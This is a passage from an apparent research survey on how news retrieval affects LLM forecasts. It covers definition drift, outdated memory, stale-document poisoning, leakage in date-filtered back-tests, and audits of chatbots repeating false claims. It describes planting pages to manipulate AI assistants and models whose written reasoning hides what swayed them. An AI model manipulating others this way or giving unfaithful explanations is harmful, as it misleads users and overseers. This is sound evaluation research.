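In definition drift, the news changes how the model interprets the question. Karkar and Chopra asked, "Will MATS applications open in March?" Without news, the model interpreted MATS as an academic programme that usually opens applications in March, and gave YES a 58% chance. That was correct. The news snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials and takes place in late March. The model reasoned that registration for a trade show opens months earlier, and lowered the chance to 35%.

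Here the model went wrong at the first step, when it restated the question. The rest of its reasoning makes sense for a trucking show. It noted that "applications" was an odd word for registering as a visitor, but didn't reconsider which MATS the question was about. The search had used only the question's wording, so it returned the MATS that gets more coverage.

Stronger models make a subtler version of this mistake. Wang and colleagues asked models whether the US Mint would release a coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September 2026. The models read that a gold coin would take months to produce and applied that timetable to every Trump coin. When they could search both the archive and the web, none gave a release more than a 35% chance. But the Mint released a $1 coin that it had fast-tracked without an announcement.

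Both teams diagnosed these failures largely from what the models wrote, which can be a poor guide to what influenced them. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed one genuine article at a time from the input of a small forecasting model. This moved the forecast by more than 0.05 in 460 cases, and in 107 of those (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs. Some of the shifts may be due to chance, since each forecast was an average of only three runs. Still, someone reading the reasoning can't be sure it will show which article moved the forecast.

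### Whether news helps stronger models

Genuine news can make small models' forecasts less accurate. Lu and Zhang found that it worsened the Brier score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 0.159 to 0.250. The model became slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but the probabilities it forecast drifted upwards as it read more documents. Xu, Tang and colleagues also warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) that news-based forecasts may be no more accurate than those of specialized numerical models, despite costing much more to produce.

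Web search usually helps larger models. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on forecasting 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life. It measured skill as 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, so zero means matching the market. Web search improved every model's overall skill, by 0.14 to 0.59, but it reduced skill in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point, and for seven of the ten models on politics. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on politics without search, but with search its Brier score was 48% higher than the market's.

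Lee and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and each category had only 30 markets. They also relied on date filters, which can let later information through. Tao and colleagues repeated their own searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known. Even with date filters on, the results practically revealed the answer for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the search service. Such leaks make search look more helpful than it is, so they can't explain why it sometimes made forecasts worse.

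Wang and colleagues used a better safeguard against leaks, an archive of pages saved before the forecast date of 1 July 2026. They tested eight models on 287 questions. Every model improved when given both the archive and screened web search. GPT-6 Astra scored best, and its Brier score fell from about 0.209 to 0.173. The archive alone accounted for about four fifths of the average gain, so leaks were not the main cause.

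The table compares the average effect of news by category in the three studies. The units differ, so only the signs and the rough order are comparable.

| Category | Karkar and Chopra: accuracy, in points | Lee and colleagues: skill against the market | Wang and colleagues: Brier Index, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | +12 | +0.07 | +4.3 |
| Economy | not tested | +0.96 | +2.7 |
| Sports | +7 | +0.39 | +0.6 |
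| Politics | +1 | −0.08 | +2.1 |
| Geopolitics | −5 | not tested | −0.7 |
| Technology | −10 | −0.03 | +6.3 |
| Entertainment or culture | −14 | not tested | +5.4 |

With news, forecasts on technology questions got worse in two studies but improved more than those in any other category in the third, so a question's category does not reliably predict whether news will help. The amount of research may matter more. Karkar and Chopra's models received ten snippets from one search, while Wang and colleagues' eight models could make up to 100 searches and page requests per question. Of those eight, the models that read more pages gained more from retrieval. Wang and colleagues also note that technology questions often ask whether a company will do something on schedule, and that the best evidence may be on the company's own website.

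Even in this favourable test, the news made the models' forecasts worse on some questions. Wang and colleagues counted a question as wrong if the models scored worse on average than a constant forecast of 0.5. With retrieval, 41 questions went from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong, while 76 were wrong either way. Seven of those 11 were about finance, a category where news helped on average.

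### When the coverage itself points the wrong way

A model can interpret the news sensibly and still forecast badly because the news is wrong about the future. Before Disney's live-action *Moana* opened, every published forecast was too high. The models in Wang and colleagues' study gave the film a 72% to 99% chance of taking more than $56.6 million in its first weekend, but it took $43.1 million. More searching would only have found the same consensus. However, the models could have been less certain. Those that found more pessimistic forecasts treated them as remote possibilities.

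News is generally more useful for learning about the present than for predicting the future. *RAP* (2026), which tests agents on trends in research attention, found that search helped them less with forecasting than with reporting the current state.

In Tao and colleagues' study, four recent models given news were less accurate than the market price, with Brier scores of 0.217 to 0.244 compared with 0.176. The models slightly beat the market when the evidence pointed towards the eventual outcome, and the whole gap came from cases where the evidence was mixed or misleading. The study's method partly guarantees this result, because a model that knew the outcomes sorted the evidence, and misleading evidence hurts anyone who relies on it. But the market did better in the same cases, so traders probably had other information. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales projections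 of at most 46,000. The market price implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000.

For the forecasts that trailed the market most, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. Misreading could still cause large gaps. One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week, when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. Three models read about this limit and still put the chance at 43% to 60%, while the market put it at 6%.

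### The choice of sources

The choice of search service matters a great deal, as we would expect if missing information is the bigger problem. Tao and colleagues sent the same initial queries to four services and found that about four in five of the pages appeared in only one service's results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 0.212 and 0.218 with three of the services, but 0.255 with Serper, which returns Google's results. That range of 0.043 is wider than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models when they all read the same evidence. A developer could therefore lose more accuracy from a poor choice of search service than from a poor choice of model.

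Old articles can also mislead models. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, got better forecasts with articles from the news service AskNews than with results from the search engine Perplexity. Perplexity sometimes returned articles several years old, which often confused the models even when their input included the publication date.

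## Outdated knowledge in the model and in the documents it retrieves

Outdated information can come from old articles, like the ones that confused the models in Lu's test, or from the model's own memory.

### Old answers from memory

Training data covers many years, so it often contains both an old fact and the fact that replaced it. If a prime minister leaves after eight years and the training data ends three months later, the data will contain eight years of articles naming her as prime minister and three months naming her successor. A model can learn both names and still answer with the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) calls this parametric temporal conflict, after the parameters in which a model stores what it has learned.

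Hossain and colleagues took 8,746 changes of office from the public database Wikidata, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They asked four small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, who holds each post, once without a date and once with a date from the successor's term at the start of the question. They counted a conflict if the old name was more probable without the date and the new name was more probable with it. They excluded cases in which the new name remained improbable even with the date, since the model had probably never learned it.

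Conflicts made up 4% to 10% of the remaining cases, depending on the model. They were most common for heads of state, reaching 23.5% in one model.

To find where the old answer arises, the researchers ran the dated question and copied the model's internal state at one layer, one of the few dozen processing steps between input and output. They then inserted that state while the model processed the plain question. At the most effective layer, this changed 72% to 85% of the outdated answers to the new name. The models had evidently learned the new name, but the plain question did not elicit it.

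Putting a date in front of the question recovered the new name in 61% to 81% of these cases. This precaution takes little effort, but the range overstates its benefit because Hossain and colleagues had used a dated question to select the cases.

These conflicts explain only a small part of the models' outdated answers. Across all 8,746 changes, each model favoured the old name 53% to 54% of the time. Conflicts account for about one in eight of those cases in Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the most conflicts. In the rest, the new name was missing, weakly learned or still less probable than the old one when a date was given. A model that had no information about either person would also favour the old name about half the time, so many of these answers may be little more than guesses.

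### Telling outdated answers from invented ones

A system that could detect outdated facts in its memory could use that to decide when to search. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models 3,511 dated questions about who held a post or owned a company. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it named someone who did not appear in the club's list of coaches. The model's confidence does not distinguish the outdated answer from the invented one. Methods based on a model's uncertainty did little better than guessing at detecting which facts had changed since training.

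Elbadry and colleagues did much better with a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. They measured how often it rates a randomly chosen changed fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.83 and 0.95, and a second classifier, which separated outdated answers from invented ones, scored between 0.89 and 0.99.

The classifier's success is surprising because a model can't have learned about a change that came after its training. When the researchers put the same question to two models, the classifier's score was almost always higher for the model whose training had ended before the change. The classifier may be detecting signs that a fact is likely to have changed, such as a year well beyond the training data or an office that often changes hands, which would still be a useful reason to search.

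The conflicts Hossain and colleagues studied were much harder to detect, with scores of 0.47 to 0.66. Both teams also needed access to the models' internal states, which customers of closed models don't have. A forecaster can avoid the problem by looking up the current office-holder every time.

### The current year

Developers often state today's date in a model's input. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested how far this changes the model's behaviour. They asked models for the current year and had them continue phrases such as "In 2024 there". A model that continues with "was" is treating 2024 as past, while "will" implies that 2024 is still to come. The year at which the past tense stops being more likely is the current year implied by the model's grammar.

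The researchers trained a small model, OLMo2-1B, to use a stated year and gave it 351 different years between 1900 and 2250. It repeated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its grammar implied that year only 1.7% of the time. Some newer models showed the same kind of gap. Qwen3.5-27B always gave the stated year when asked, but its grammar matched that year in 53% of cases. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B gave the stated year 100% of the time, and its grammar matched in 1% of cases.

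This is a harsh test, because a forecaster needs to shift the year it assumes is current by only one or two years, not a century. The test also measured verb tense, not forecasts. But it suggests that a model's ability to state today's date is weak evidence that it will treat last year's events as past.

### An invented example: the minister who has already left

Suppose a question opens on 1 November 2026 and asks whether a country's finance minister will leave office by 31 December. The forecasting model's training data ends in January 2026, when the minister was Berg. Berg resigned in March after weeks of pressure, and Lind took over.

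The forecaster's outdated knowledge has Berg as the minister, so it searches for "Berg resignation". If the search returns only February articles in which opposition parties demand Berg's resignation, the forecaster might estimate a 40% chance of a departure. If it also finds the report of the resignation but still treats Berg as the minister in the question, it might treat the event as having already happened and answer 97%.

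The question is about Lind. If finance ministers in this country serve two years on average and are about equally likely to leave at any time, the chance that one leaves within two months is roughly 8%. If Lind stays, the squared error is 0.006 for a forecast of 8%, 0.16 for 40% and 0.94 for 97%.

Taking the median of several runs would not help much, since the model has the same outdated knowledge in every run. Stating the date may not help either, because the model can't infer from it who the minister is. It would be better to search for the office by title, without a name, and then add Lind's name and starting date to the question before the model makes its forecast.

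### When memory and retrieved text disagree

Even after finding the right article, a model has to accept it over its own memory. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge whether claims were true. They first asked each model repeatedly without evidence, and counted it as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. They then gave accurate evidence to the models that had been wrong, and gave altered evidence to those that had been right.

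Accurate evidence corrected 41% of DeepSeek-V3's confident mistakes, and 67% of its mistakes on questions where its answers had varied between runs. For GPT-4o-mini, accurate evidence corrected only 25% of confident mistakes, while altered evidence overturned 60% of confident correct answers.

That comparison may put the accurate evidence at a disadvantage, because GPT-4o wrote the altered evidence specifically to contradict the original, while the accurate evidence came from fact-checking collections and may have been less direct. Still, the results show limits to the general tendency to follow coherent text that Zhang and Stadie described. Sun and colleagues also found that models accepted evidence about events after their cutoff more readily than evidence against a confident mistake. A model may therefore accept an article about a new earthquake more readily than one saying that a familiar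 minister has left office. In extreme cases, a model can mistake a true report of a recent event for a fabrication.

### Documents that no longer apply

Retrieval can also replace a correct answer with an outdated one. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One example is the Chevron doctrine, under which US courts deferred to federal agencies for four decades until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024.

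For each case, they first asked a model the question without any document. If the answer was correct, they asked again with an outdated document in the input, a single sentence that gave its year and the old recommendation. In medicine, this document overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, even though the prompt contained no instruction to trust it. These figures rest on 53 and 51 questions, so each has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

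An instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge when the two conflicted raised the rates to 66% and 75%. This helps with new information, but it also makes outdated documents more harmful.

The next table gives the share of correct answers that an outdated document overturned in each domain. "Neutral" means the document gave only its year and the recommendation. "Follow" means the prompt also called the document the most current one and told the model to follow it. Each figure rests on 37 to 60 questions, and the medical figures differ slightly from those above because the question set was slightly different.

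| Domain | Qwen2.5-7B, neutral | Qwen2.5-7B, follow | Llama-3.1-8B, neutral | Llama-3.1-8B, follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 36% | 76% | 30% | 66% |
| Law | 44% | 62% | 17% | 20% |
| Software | 29% | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Platform policy | 41% | 54% | 15% | 42% |

Larger models were not reliably safer. When told to follow the document, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama lost 91% of its correct medical answers, while the small version lost 66%.

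Ahmed and colleagues also ran a stress test on GPT-5.5, which answered between 92% and 100% of the questions correctly without a document. An outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The paper doesn't state whether the prompt told GPT-5.5 to follow the document. Since that instruction roughly doubled the medical rates for the small models, this medical result is poor evidence of how GPT-5.5 would respond under a neutral prompt.

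When given the current version of the medical guidance, the models correctly answered at least 86 of the 87 questions. They seem to follow a relevant document whether or not it still applies.

Asking a model to judge whether a document was outdated didn't solve the problem. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. In a separate run, when instructed to follow the document, it still gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without a document.

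### Publication dates and end dates

To see whether dates help, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 changes in guidance where the old guidance had a known end date. They gave the models each old document twice, changing only the date of the question. One date fell before the change, when the document still applied, and the other fell after it.

When the prompt gave only the dates of the document and the question, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 of the 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 7. When the prompt also gave the date the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases. Llama switched in 47 if the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 if it was in a small table. Smaller models improved much less.

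It is partly reasonable for a model not to switch on dates alone, because a guideline from 2015 may still be in force in 2026, and a model can't tell from its age whether anyone has replaced it. The experiment shows that large models can compare a date with a stated limit, but the developer still has to find out what the limit is, which is harder.

### Ranking newer documents first

A system can also try to keep outdated documents out of the model's input. Ahmed and colleagues built a collection with one current and two outdated documents for each question. Ordinary dense retrieval returned the document closest in meaning. Their re-ranker took the four closest documents and scored each one:

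score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions that one rule supersedes another.

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. In a collection that runs from 1985 to 2025, a document from 2013 has a recency of 0.7 and one from 2021 has 0.9. The newer document gets only 0.1 points more for its date, so the older one ranks first if its similarity is more than 0.2 higher.

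With correct dates, re-ranking reduced wrong answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. GPT-4o's error rate fell from 70% to 61% in law and from 62% to 53% in medicine, though these rates appear to include questions the model would have got wrong without any document. The benefit nearly vanished when the documents had no dates. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document, so it did worse than ranking by similarity alone.

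### What carries over to news

None of these documents were news stories, so the rates probably don't transfer to news. Medical guidance can stay valid for decades, while a news report can be outdated within days. A news search also tends to return several articles, and a newer one often reports the change explicitly. Ahmed and colleagues' main test gave the model one outdated sentence with nothing to contradict it, which is closer to the situation of a forecaster whose search missed the newer story.

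The underlying weakness probably does carry over, as Lu's test and the Gaganyaan forecasts suggest. A model that can date an article correctly may still apply it wrongly.

Re-ranking by date should help more with news, where a few days' difference often matters and most articles carry a date. But the newest article isn't always the best. It may repeat an old claim or report a rumour, while the latest official statement may be a month old and still in force. Recency scores also need a suitable scale. In a collection covering ten years, two articles a week apart would get almost the same score under the formula above.

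Stating an end date looks more promising, because many news reports contain one. For example, "The launch is planned for 17 April" is outdated after 17 April. A system could extract such dates and tell the model when they have passed. For facts without an end date, such as who holds an office, it would have to search for newer information. No experiment has yet measured how much adding end dates would improve news forecasts.

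### Back-tests in which the model already knows the answer

A back-test asks a model about past events as if it were forecasting from an earlier date. The model may have learned about later events in training, in which case it can recall the outcome instead of forecasting it. Such a test also hides the errors that outdated memory causes in live forecasting, because a model that has already learned about Lind won't search for Berg.

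The usual precaution is to test a model only on events after its knowledge cutoff. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) accepts a question only if the forecast date is on or after the model's stated cutoff and before the outcome. But it treats the stated cutoff as approximate, since a model's knowledge can end at different times for different topics. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months or using the model's release date, because the model cannot have been trained on anything later. Even the release date can fail as a limit if a developer later adds facts to the model's standing instructions. Anthropic reportedly told a version of Claude with a November 2024 cutoff that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025.

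The choice of questions can also give away answers. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 back-test with a known answer, that answer must be No. They found that at least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' questions could have resolved only one way by the time of the test. A forecaster that used this pattern would get those questions right without forecasting anything.

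### Date-limited searches

Pages that reveal an answer too early, like the one about Nihon Hidankyo's prize, turn up often. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested search engines' date filters on about 390 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They collected roughly 100 pages per question and had a language model look for information from after the question's opening date. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Including strong hints, the figures were 71% and 81%.

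They describe four ways this happens:

- The site updates an old page. A missile database first published in 2017 listed North Korean launches up to 2023.
- A sidebar links to newer stories. A 2016 article carried a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023.
- The page gives a false date. A page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- Something is missing. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 showed no war, which suggested the answer to a question about whether one would start by 2024.

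Later information in the retrieved pages can greatly improve scores. For 93 questions from 2025, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 with pages that contained no later information, and 0.108 (lower is better) with pages that contained strong hints or the answer. El Lahib and colleagues had picked questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the average effect on a back-test would be smaller. The pages without later information gave no real benefit, since the model scored 0.244 without any pages.

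The problem is also worse for older questions. About 46% of the Google pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

A filter that reads the search results can remove most leaks. Ma and colleagues limited searches by date and then had another model check each result's title, text and date for later information. This model wasn't given the question, so it couldn't choose results according to the answer. An audit found that 1.37% of the results that passed still leaked. Each forecast in their test could use up to 20 results, so if the leaks were spread randomly, a forecast with 20 results would have a 24% chance of including at least one. In practice the leaks probably cluster around certain questions, and many of them won't reveal the answer.

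Filtering by date can also remove legitimate evidence. Tao and colleagues point out that a filter drops any page without a date, even if it was online at the time, while keeping a match preview that the publisher later rewrote as a match report. Their saved search results avoid both errors because everything in them was available when the search took place. But someone has to save the results before the outcome is known, so this method doesn't work for older questions.

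### Telling a model to forget

Some researchers tell a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that such instructions produced the earlier answer about 82.5% of the time when the question asked directly about a fact that had changed, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event had affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to use only knowledge from before the end of 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020. Models tended to answer 2021, when the Games were held after the pandemic delayed them.

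Better instructions help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate the cutoff and recall relevant facts with their dates before answering. On a filtered set of the indirect questions, scored by a stricter measure than Gao and colleagues had used, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. Even with the best method for GPT-4o, about a third of the answers were wrong, too many for a back-test.

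Forecasts are a more demanding test, because a known outcome can influence a model's probability without appearing in its explanation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions. Some had resolved before all of the models' cutoffs and others after all of them. The models did much better on the older questions, as expected. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because news coverage of elections and wars is so extensive.

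The older questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that quarter, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On later questions, which neither model's training data covered, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. This is good evidence that DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions came from memory, although it involves only two models.

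Models trained to reason at length mentioned later events in only about 1% of their explanations, yet they had a larger remaining gap than the other models. Gao and colleagues found the opposite pattern on their indirect questions, where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 less than 16%. The results may differ because the two teams measured different things. A reasoning model can work out what someone in 2018 would have said about the Olympics, but what it learned in training about later events may still influence the probability it gives. Methods that look for leaks in a forecast's written reasoning, such as the one that Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) propose in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, can miss this influence.

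Financial back-tests have the same problem. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that models could recall exact economic and market figures from before their cutoffs, and that neither instructing them to respect the date nor hiding company names prevented this. The Bitcoin replay in *AutoRedTrader*, for example, covered March and April 2023, so any model with a later cutoff may have learned how the price moved. Such a model could earn more in the replay than in live trading. It could also resist a false story because it had memorized the real events, and the replay would then overstate the agent's robustness.

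## False reports repeated by public AI assistants

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a page on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It ranked him first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Although the site gets little traffic, ChatGPT and Google were both presenting the ranking as fact within 24 hours, Germain says in the Scientific American podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

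Germain also published a page about made-up traffic officers who were good at hula-hooping. The podcast's host searched for the topic during the interview. Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above the search results, described a Portland sergeant who used hoops to direct traffic.

Like a simple forecaster, an assistant with web search depends on the pages it retrieves. A huge number of pages about Plato agree, so one false page makes little difference to an answer about him. But according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, hardly anyone had written about hot-dog-eating journalists or even searched for them. So Germain's page was the best match, and nothing contradicted it.

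Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with a page about a later contest, but the assistant kept naming Germain. By then, several blog posts and Germain's own BBC article had mentioned the ranking. The BBC article said the ranking was false, but Germain suspects it still helped him keep the title. One failed attempt is not enough to confirm this, but if he is right, the assistant gave weight to mentions of the claim whether or not they endorsed it.

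Companies already exploit topics that few web pages cover. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind, and about 44% of the time it referred to a ranking that a company had published with itself in first place. Many forecasting questions are also obscure. Perhaps only a handful of pages discuss whether a particular company will open a factory by March, compared with plenty on who will win a presidential election.

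A source can exploit such a gap without inventing anything. Less than two weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability (*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, 2026). ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which presents itself as a local news outlet but had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. The Beacon is one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive House race, and NPR could not find out who runs them.

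AI assistants can repeat a false claim in breaking news before fact-checkers have widely debunked it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that on 20 October 2026 a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked about it. When AFP asked again after the video had been widely debunked, the tools cited the fact-checks.

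Microsoft explained that little reliable information existed at the time of the first query. This explanation suits Microsoft's interests, but it fits the change in the answers. Anyone trading on news would want an answer during that early period.

### Ordinary news questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest audit of news answers. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports a sample of 2,709 answers in 14 languages, of which 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had some issue.

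The 45% includes answers with sourcing problems as well as false ones. The EBU (2025) found that sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attribution, were the most common and affected 31% of answers, while major accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini raised the average considerably because 76% of its answers had significant issues. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. According to the full report by the EBU and BBC, most of the difference came from sourcing, where Gemini had significant problems in 72% of its answers and the others in less than 25%.

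The 20% figure combines invented details with outdated information, so we can't tell from it how common outdated answers are. Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* describes a clear example from the study, in which Copilot gave wrong results for Portugal's parliamentary elections because it ignored the election of May 2025. In another, Gemini denied that Boeing's astronauts had been stranded on the International Space Station, dismissing a true story as a misinterpretation, which is roughly the opposite of the mistake in Germain's hot dog example.

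*Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) summarizes a replication that a Polish research organization presented in January 2026, with similar results. The EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The assistants have changed considerably since 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to their present accuracy.

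A newer audit, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), tested six chatbots on emerging news. It reports that accuracy differed substantially between regions and was fragile when the prompt was imperfect. Audit results therefore depend partly on how auditors word their questions.

### Questions about false claims

NewsGuard regularly tests the leading chatbots on ten false claims that are spreading online. It prompts each chatbot about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it (Dataconomy, 2025). With 11 chatbots, this gives 330 answers per round.

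NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Meanwhile, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as more of them gained web search. NewsGuard classifies every response as a false answer, a non-response or a debunking, so the share of debunkings must have risen from 51% to 65%. If we count only the questions that the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the near-doubling in the title. A chatbot that gives two correct answers and one false one where it previously declined to answer may even be an improvement, depending on what the user does with the false one.

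The rate also varies too much from month to month for two months to establish a trend. It was 28% in June 2025, according to Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, and 20% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). It then jumped to 35% in August. In January 2026 it was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The chatbots probably didn't become that much worse between July and August. Each round tests only ten claims, so a few unusually convincing ones can raise the rate by several points. NewsGuard blamed June's high rate on a surge of breaking news.

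Scores for individual chatbots are even noisier. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* lists August 2025 rates from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. If each chatbot gave 30 answers, Claude's 10% is three answers.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a joint test with NewsGuard in July 2026. The test used a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China or Iran, but left out the malicious requests. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots rejected the premise. Over the whole test, they debunked the narrative about three quarters of the time.

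An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the claim at the beginning, analysed the premise or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

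Unlike most audits, NPR's had a baseline: it put the same questions to ordinary search engines. A search failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood, and an AI tool failed if it did not challenge the claim at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search results, but the AI summaries above those results failed more often. Microsoft Bing's summaries did not debunk most of the claims they summarized. People who switch from search links to a chatbot may therefore see fewer unchallenged falsehoods, while those who read only the AI summary may see more.

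Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. The objection is fair if the result is read as the share of all answers that are false. But the test shows how assistants behave when someone asks about a falsehood, which people are more likely to do when it is spreading.

### Questions about voting

The midterms prompted several audits with very different results. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) gave real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Errors in 5.9% of the answers about how to vote could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates and policies,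 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

Accuracy varied more between chatbots than between questions. On voting questions, about one in three of Claude's answers contained wrong or outdated information, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. When asked about Michigan's 4th district, for instance, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded that part of the test had used its interface for software developers, where some safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had compared this interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

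The start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers to election questions, according to AFP. For example, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline. Differences in answer length could explain part of the gap between 5% and 40%. If each statement has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 25 statements has a 40% chance of containing an error, and an answer with three has a 6% chance. Differences in how strictly the answers were graded could matter just as much.

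In a test published on 24 October, The Washington Post collected about 3,000 voter guides from chatbots. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes the result as an error rate of nearly 48%, but that figure is the share of cases in which the chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address. When they did find a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. By these figures, the chatbots gave the right district in about 41% of cases, the wrong one in 11% and none in 48%. The wrong answers are more worrying than the missing ones, since a voter without an answer knows to look elsewhere.

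Matching an address to a district is also a different skill from reading the news. Other errors in the guides are more like the hot-dog test. One Missouri guide included a Senate seat that was not up for election. According to Wilkins, the false voting information usually came from other AI-generated websites.

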